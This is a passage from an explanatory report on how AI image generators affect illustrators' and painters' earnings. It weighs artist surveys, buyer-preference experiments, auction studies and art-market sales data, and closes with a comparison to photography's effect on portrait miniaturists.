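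Several artists can also report the same lost job. Suppose the brewery asks three illustrators for a quote, each asks for £500, and the brewery then uses an image generator. All three can truthfully say they lost work to AI, and their losses add up to £1,500, although the brewery would have paid only one of them £500. This affects estimates of the money lost more than the percentage of artists who have lost something. The photographers' £104.7 million, which adds up members' losses, could count many fees more than once.

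Other losses go unreported in surveys because artists don't know about them. A new café that generates its menu illustrations with AI has no reason to contact an illustrator, so no illustrator learns of the missed job. An illustrator may also lose work to a competitor who uses a generator and charges less, but think the competitor had a better portfolio. In the Nikkei survey, 24% of those whose income had fallen blamed competitors' use of AI, but they could only count the cases they knew about.

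Before mentioning AI, a better survey would ask artists for the number of commissions and the total fees on their invoices for this year and last. Researchers could then ask the clients who stopped commissioning what they did instead. A brewery, for example, knows how many of its last ten labels it made with AI, and it has less reason than an illustrator to overstate the number. Some clients might hide their use of AI to avoid bad publicity, so researchers would also need to check their answers against the artwork.

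### Work that changes but doesn't disappear

Artists can usually see how the jobs they still get have changed, so their answers about briefs and deadlines are more reliable than their explanations for why they have fewer clients. The Bookseller's *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds* quotes the Association of Illustrators' conclusion that AI was changing "how commissions are structured, valued and carried out".

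In the 2026 survey, 62% of illustrators had received AI images in a client's brief or mood board (pictures showing the look the client wants). A rough AI image can help clients who struggle to describe what they have in mind, but it also sets the composition, colours and expressions before the illustrator starts. The illustrator then has to copy those choices or persuade the client to give them up, even though clients used to pay illustrators partly to come up with the idea.

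**Jobs correcting AI images.** 新京报 reports that 36% of the illustrators had been asked to copy, alter or redraw an AI image. Corrêa de Brito (2026), in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*, says the same 36% had been hired to copy AI art. The difference matters for income, because an illustrator who is asked but refuses earns nothing from the request. Comics artists told the Association that they had lost jobs to AI but had also been paid to redraw or refine AI art.

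Jobs correcting AI images can pay badly for the time they take. Suppose an illustrator would charge £700 for a label that takes two days. The client offers £250 to correct an AI version, thinking it needs only an hour or two. If redrawing the hands, lettering and bottle takes her a day and a half, she earns about £167 a day instead of £350. The client may also see the picture as his own and refuse to pay for a usage licence. If she can fix it in half a day, she earns £500 a day, so the work can be worth taking when she sees the image before agreeing a price.

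Clients had pressed 31% of the UK illustrators surveyed to lower their fees and had asked 27% to work faster. Members of the Freelance League who had lost income described the same demands, often with a requirement to use AI. In one example in Creative Boom, a cover fee fell from about £450 to £350, or 22%. An illustrator who draws ten such covers a year would earn about £1,000 less for the same number of covers.

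In a survey by Jiang and colleagues, 33% of artists reported shorter deadlines and 65% reported no change. The respondents overwhelmingly disliked AI but evidently weren't blaming it for everything, which makes the reports of shorter deadlines more believable.

Some clients now want art made without AI. In the Nikkei survey, 24% of creators had faced demands to prove they hadn't used AI. One artist in Jiang and colleagues' study records most of her drawing process in case someone accuses her of using AI. The recording protects her reputation, but clients don't usually pay for the time it takes.

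Attitudes to AI differ by trade. About a third of the artists in that study had clients or bosses who encouraged AI, about a third had ones who discouraged it, and the rest had ones who did neither. One illustrator said her publishing clients strongly enforced a ban on AI, while her advertising clients were more relaxed. Many conventions also bar AI images from their artists' stalls. A reputation for drawing by hand can bring in business for illustrators who sell there, and one printmaker said the spread of AI art had "just brought me more customers".

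Employers seem to ask artists to use AI more often than freelance clients do. Staff artists in the study described managers who treated using it as almost compulsory. In the Society of Authors' survey two years earlier, only 5% of illustrators had used AI because a publisher or other client asked them to.

### Beginners and people who leave

Most of these surveys ask working artists about the work they have lost, and they probably miss much of the harm to beginners. A graduate who has never had a client has no lost work to report. If a brewery uses a generator for a label that could have been her first commission, she won't know. She may also not belong to a trade body or follow its accounts, so she is unlikely to see the questionnaire.

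In Adobe's survey, younger creatives were the least excited about AI, while mid-career professionals and people already earning from their content were among the most enthusiastic. Adobe suggests that confidence and stable work matter more than age. An established illustrator can use AI to answer clients faster, but a beginner may see it taking the simple jobs she hoped to start with.

Digital Camera World reports that the organisations behind the January campaign also worry about the loss of entry-level and mid-level jobs. The worry is reasonable, since clients are most likely to use AI for simple pictures. But the campaign's figures come from members who already have careers, so they can't show how many people failed to start one.

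Adobe also surveyed 3,300 people in eleven countries who were training for creative work. The survey therefore excluded anyone who had already decided against such work because of AI. To measure AI's effect on beginners, a researcher could ask illustrators who graduated in different years how long they took to earn their first £1,000, then check whether recent graduates took longer in the kinds of work that AI generators do well.

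Evidence on artists leaving the field is just as limited. In the Nikkei survey, 6% of respondents, or about 18 people, had decided to stop creative work or were considering it. A costume designer and illustrator in the study by Jiang and colleagues was planning a PhD in another subject because she saw ChatGPT replacing her. Another illustrator had watched younger artists "giving up because they don't see a future in art". Few of these people had left when they answered.

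Those who do leave drop out of later surveys, as they do from earnings data. If 400 of 1,000 illustrators have lost work to AI and 100 of those 400 don't answer the next survey, the share who have lost work drops from 40% to 33%, although nobody has regained a client. The photographers' unchanged 58% could mean that no more photographers were losing work to AI, or that photographers who had newly lost work replaced those who had left.

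Some of the fall in full-time work among Hireillo's respondents could also come from changes in who took part, since over a third of them lived in non-English-speaking countries, according to downthetubes. Even a survey that followed the same illustrators every year would need to ask why people left the field, because many quit long before image generators arrived. Pay may be one reason, as only 21% of the illustrators who answered Creative Boom in 2026 thought theirs was fair.

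### UNESCO's projection for 2028

In February 2026 UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, warned that by 2028 generative AI would cost music creators 24% of their revenue and people in audiovisual work 21% of their income, according to UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* (2026). Neither figure covers illustrators or painters, although the headline refers to artists.

Both percentages match those in a study that the consultancy PMP Strategy carried out in 2024 for CISAC, an international confederation of collecting societies. The consultants modelled how much of creators' revenue would be at risk as AI output spread. The study covered music and audiovisual work such as film and television, so it has no equivalent estimate for pictures. The results are forecasts that depend on assumptions about how quickly audiences and companies will accept AI output.

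UNESCO's report covers cultural policy in more than 120 countries, so readers may think the projection came from a worldwide survey of artists' earnings. UN News doesn't name a study behind the two percentages. It also presents a share of revenue at risk as a likely fall in income, although creators may earn money from other work.

Musicians' losses are a poor guide to illustrators' losses. A songwriter receives royalties from many listeners, so her income can shrink gradually as AI music takes a share of the market. An illustrator with a few regular clients can lose a fifth of her income when one of them leaves, while a colleague who works for children's publishers loses nothing. A painter who sells canvases through a gallery depends on buyers who want an original object. Applying UNESCO's 21% to the median UK visual artist's £12,500 would give a loss of £2,625 a year, but no research on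 illustrators or painters supports that figure.

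## Painters and original works: buyers' preferences and art sales

Most of the evidence so far concerns artists who supply pictures as files, whereas a painter usually sells a unique object. An image generator can produce a picture of a harbour in seconds, but the customer gets a file that she can print as often as she likes. A canvas has a size and a surface that a screen doesn't show, and the buyer knows who painted it. These qualities widen the gap in value between human work and an AI image, by an amount that depends on why the buyer wants a picture.

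### Which of a painter's sales are most at risk

The table ranks a painter's sources of income by how easily an AI image could replace each one. The ranking is a judgement based on how each kind of sale works, since no published study seems to have measured the losses.

| Source of income | What the buyer mainly wants | Closest AI substitute | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book covers and other commercial pictures | A file that fits a brief | A generated file | High |
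| Decorative pictures for hotels, offices and homes | The right size, colours and mood | A generated image printed on canvas | High |
| Prints of the painter's own work | A picture she likes, sometimes by a painter she follows | A generated print | Medium to high |
| Portrait commissions | A likeness that looks painted | A photograph restyled by a generator | Medium, and lower if the client wants to sit for the painter |
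| Originals sold through galleries | An object by a particular person | None that is close | Low |

Few painters live on gallery sales alone. For example, a painter might sell eight canvases a year through a gallery at £1,000 each and keep half, or £4,000. With another £3,000 from prints and £2,400 from four portraits, she earns £9,400 in total. If her print income halves and one portrait client uses an AI image generator instead, she loses £2,100, or 22% of her income, even though her gallery sales haven't changed.

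### What people say when they know AI made a picture

*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which psychologists measure the value of authorship by showing people the same picture with different labels. When people read that AI made a painting, they like it less and find it less beautiful, profound, creative and valuable.

One experiment in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* imitated a gallery. The researchers told 405 US adults that two paintings were for sale at the "Lenham Private Gallery" and credited each to either a painter called Jamie Kendricks or an AI. Across the research, people valued work less if they thought AI had made it, even when the AI had only assisted a human artist. But they gave the human partner more credit if they had first seen art made by AI alone. Horton, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business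 School that artists at fairs should remind visitors how much of the art on Etsy comes from algorithms.

Across six studies in *The Psychology of Artistic Authenticity*, Dillion, Hester and colleagues (2026) found that art feels authentic when it appears to reveal its maker's experiences, emotions and intentions. A painter can talk about these with buyers who visit her studio, but someone browsing her prints online may learn only her name.

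Surveys also suggest that people prefer human-made work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. For *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, Béchard and Kreiman asked 150 US adults to imagine learning that AI had made their favourite work of art. About 62% said they would like it less, 32% that their feelings wouldn't change and 5% that they would like it more. But respondents in these surveys didn't have to spend any money, and the favourites in the second were works such as *The Starry Night* and *The Catcher in the Rye*, which people already associated with a famous maker. People choosing a picture for the hallway may care much less whether AI made it.

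### What people pay

A buyer might offer more for a painter's picture because it is better or because a person made it. *Creative destruction* (2026) separates these reasons in a real-money market for computer games, where only some buyers are told how each game was made. If human-made games have a bigger advantage among the buyers who are told, those buyers must value the human maker.

For *Valuing AI Art* (2024), Lane, Pickard and Walker used an online survey to find human and AI pictures that people couldn't tell apart, then planned laboratory auctions of them for 240 people in four groups. A gap in bids between people told a picture was made by a human and people told it was made by AI would therefore come mainly from the label. The resulting 2025 paper, *No silver lining*, reported that consumers were indifferent between human and AI production.

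That result doesn't rule out a small premium, because with 60 people in each group and a standard deviation in bids of £2.33, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 50p. The team therefore planned a larger experiment, described in *Valuing AI Art* (2026), with 252 people in each group, enough to detect a difference of about 58p. Each person receives £12 and bids against three other people on ten A5 prints or on ten mugs with haiku printed on them. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Since a winner's own bid doesn't affect the price she pays, each person does best to bid what the item is worth to her.

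*A Silver Lining?* (2026), a notice from Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH), announces a working paper published in July by researchers who had expected lower bids for AI work. The old title has become a question, which hints at a more mixed result but doesn't show how much buyers would pay for human authorship.

These auctions use A5 prints worth a few pounds, not £1,000 canvases, so they are mainly relevant to income from prints and decorative pictures. Participants also spend money the researchers gave them, and none has met the artist.

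In another auction, described in *The Creativity of AI*, participants rated AI-generated drawings as more creative than human ones and bid more for them when the subject was a landscape. They liked the detail, composition and colour, and mistakes in the drawings didn't put them off. This is discouraging for painters who depend on the decorative market, where landscapes are a staple.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the beginning of a short story and told them that either a person or AI had written it. Those who thought AI had written it rated it lower, but they spent as long reading and were willing to pay as much, and do as much work, to find out how it ended. Stories differ from paintings, which people also display and discuss with guests, but the result is still a reason not to treat the 72.9% who say they would pay more as a forecast of sales.

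### When nobody labels the picture

Pictures online often have no reliable label, so buyers have to guess whether a person or AI made them. Chen and colleagues analysed a test that a popular blog ran in 2024, in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human or AI work. The median respondent got 60% right, compared with about 50% from guessing. AI made 52% of the pictures and 56% of respondents' favourites.

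People tended to believe that a person had made the picture they liked best. They judged their favourite to be human work 77% of the time, while other respondents judged the same pictures to be human work 55% of the time. This held for both AI and human pictures. It isn't clear whether people enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or think a person made it because they enjoy it.

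Among respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made work as their favourite, and 80% of that group believed a person had made it. Buyers' dislike of AI therefore does little to protect painters on websites where sellers don't disclose how they work. A customer who wants to support human artists could unknowingly pay extra for an AI-generated print.

The test probably makes AI art look somewhat better than it is. The organiser chose pictures from people who make AI art and removed those with obvious defects, such as malformed hands. The paintings also appeared on a screen, which hides the texture and scale of a fifteenth-century panel. But a painter's prints lose those qualities too, as do her originals when she advertises them online.

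Labels could restore the advantage if buyers trust them. From August 2026, EU rules require galleries, auction houses and digital platforms to label AI-generated content in the art they show, according to *The Art Basel and UBS Art Market Report 2026* (McAndrew, 2026). Labelling is harder when people and generators share the work. TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art* describes this practice as "human washing". Some painters earn a fee from it, but they are hand-painting a composition that isn't their own. Buyers who pay for a maker's experiences and intentions would presumably want to know this.

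### Professional artists and laypeople using the same generator

Painters could also use generators, and their training might give them an advantage over clients who use them. Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, tested this with 50 professional artists, who had 22 years' experience on average, and 49 laypeople with similar education. Everyone used the same generator. In one task they tried to copy a picture as closely as possible, and in the other they tried to make one as different as possible from a given picture. For each attempt, participants had two minutes and up to 30 words to describe the picture they wanted, then chose the best of four results.

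Software scored how similar each result was to the original, with 1 meaning identical. Artists did slightly better at both tasks. Their copies typically scored around 0.9, and laypeople's scored about 0.03 lower. In the second task, where a lower score was better, artists' pictures scored about 0.02 lower than laypeople's. Artists were no better at choosing among the four results, although the four were usually so alike that the choice made little difference.

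The researchers also gave both tasks to GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model. Its descriptions worked about as well as the artists' for copying and better on average for making something different, but artists produced the best single picture in each task. Newer models would probably do better.

Professional skill therefore transfers to image generators, but a client working alone can get most of the same result. Painters thus have little reason to expect high fees for operating a generator. The experiment's limits of two minutes and 30 words may understate what an artist could do in a whole day, and a picture that differs from the original won't necessarily sell. The experiment also didn't test painters' other advantages, since no one had to handle paint or choose whose work to own.

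### Gallery sales in 2025

If AI images were taking many buyers from painters, sales of cheaper art should weaken first. McAndrew estimates that worldwide sales of art and antiques rose 4% in 2025 to $59.6 billion across 41.5 million transactions, an average of about $1,400 each. A few very expensive works raise the average, so the typical sale was smaller and within an ordinary painter's price range.

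McAndrew surveyed about 1,650 dealers. Their annual sales are a rough guide to the prices they charge.

| Dealer's annual sales | Sales in 2025 | Buyers and profits |
|---|---|---|
| Under $250,000 | Up by at least 10% | Buyers per dealer down 40%, to 29 |
| $250,000 to $500,000 | Up by at least 10% | 45% less profitable, 30% more profitable |
| $1 million to $10 million | No growth | |
| Over $10 million | Up 3% | Buyers per dealer up 40%, to 125 |

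The smallest dealers therefore did better than the middle of the market, the opposite of what would happen if AI images were replacing paintings on a large scale. Their loss of buyers is more worrying. If a dealer's sales rose 10% while the number of buyers fell 40%, each remaining buyer spent about 83% more on average. Dealers might lose buyers this way if casual customers who used to buy a small landscape were now printing an AI one.

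Other explanations are at least as likely. Tariffs and shipping costs pushed dealers towards local collectors, and among the smallest dealers the local share of sales to private collectors rose to 71%. The dealers who answered the survey may also have differed from year to year.

The survey is least informative about the part of the market where painters are most exposed, because it covers mainly established dealers and leaves out more than 300,000 very small businesses and sole traders. McAndrew does allow for their sales in the overall total. But a painter who sells £60 prints through her own social media account could lose all her customers without affecting any dealer's answers.

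Auction results are even weaker evidence of most painters' incomes. Riva (2026), in *Art is now a popularity contest. Beware the consequences*, notes that auction sales of post-war and contemporary art fell for the fourth year running in 2025, to $4.5 billion. Riva blames the decline, which began around the time image generators became popular, on collectors and galleries who built up young artists on social media and then lost interest. The seller at auction is also usually a collector, so a living painter receives at most a small resale royalty.

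### The market for AI art

Some collectors pay high prices for AI art. Christie's held its first sale devoted to AI art, Augmented Intelligence, in early 2025. About 6,500 people signed a protest against it, according to *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025), but the auction beat expectations and made over $700,000. *AI's Art Market Test, The Results Are In*, by eacavaliere, reports that a work by Refik Anadol sold for $277,200, more than a third of the total, and one by Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst for $94,500.

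These buyers were paying for work by identifiable artists. Anadol has an established career, and the Herndon and Dryhurst work had appeared in the Whitney Biennial, a major exhibition in New York. Even Botto, an AI system that produces art with little human direction, has a known creator, Mario Klingemann, and a community of about 5,000 people whose feedback guides it. The Art Newspaper (2025) put Botto's earnings at $6 million. Works like these compete with paintings for collectors' money, but the Christie's total was only about 0.001% of the year's art sales.

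Galleries report little demand for AI art. Artsy (2026), an online art marketplace, polled more than 300 gallery professionals in February. 41% said AI rarely came up in conversations with collectors, 16% said collectors actively avoided work made with AI, and 15% had met curious collectors who didn't necessarily buy. Only 9% considered AI-generated art a legitimate new medium. Most galleries said none of their artists used AI in their work, although 57% of galleries used it to write emails and other messages.

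The poll is good evidence that collectors aren't asking galleries for AI pictures in place of paintings. It can't measure how many people have stopped visiting galleries because they now decorate their homes with generated prints, since gallery owners don't meet those people. Respondents also make their living selling human work, which may affect how they judge AI pictures.

No published study appears to isolate the effect of AI on painters' sales. The experiments measure preferences for cheap or hypothetical purchases, and the market figures lack a comparison group unaffected by AI. A researcher could better estimate this effect with sales records from a site that sells both prints and originals, by checking whether prints of easily generated subjects, such as beaches and flowers, lost sales relative to originals by the same painters.

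### Photography and portrait painters

People often compare image generators with photography. Eisenmann and colleagues cite researchers who expect generators, like cameras, to change how artists work without replacing them. In Artsy's poll, 36% of respondents expected AI to become an established tool for making art, much as photography did.

Photography became available to the public in 1839, and within a few decades it had taken over most of the trade in small, inexpensive portraits. Painters of miniatures, the tiny portraits that people carried or gave as keepsakes, lost most of their customers, and some became photographers or coloured photographs by hand. Wealthy sitters kept commissioning large oil portraits, and many families who could never have afforded a painter had their photographs taken.

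Photography replaced cheap portraits most easily and large originals by known painters least easily, which resembles the ranking of painters' income above. Most photographs, like most AI images, probably did not replace an artist's work, but miniaturists still lost work to photography.

Unlike photography, image generators create little new work for the artists they displace. A photographer had to be in the room with the sitter, so every town needed one, and miniaturists could take up the trade because they already knew how to pose and flatter a face. A client can use an image generator without hiring anyone, and the experiment with artists and laypeople suggests that she would gain only a little by paying a professional to write the prompt.

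Early photographers couldn't offer much of what painters could, including colour and imagined scenes. AI image generators can produce both, and can imitate brushwork, because developers trained them on pictures of paintings. The camera's inventors didn't need existing portraits to make it work, so nineteenth-century painters had no training data to license and no equivalent complaint about copying.

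Victorian customers could also usually tell a photograph from an oil painting at a glance. Someone choosing a print online today often can't tell whether a person or an AI made it, so a painter who wants buyers to pay more for human work has to convince them that she made it herself.
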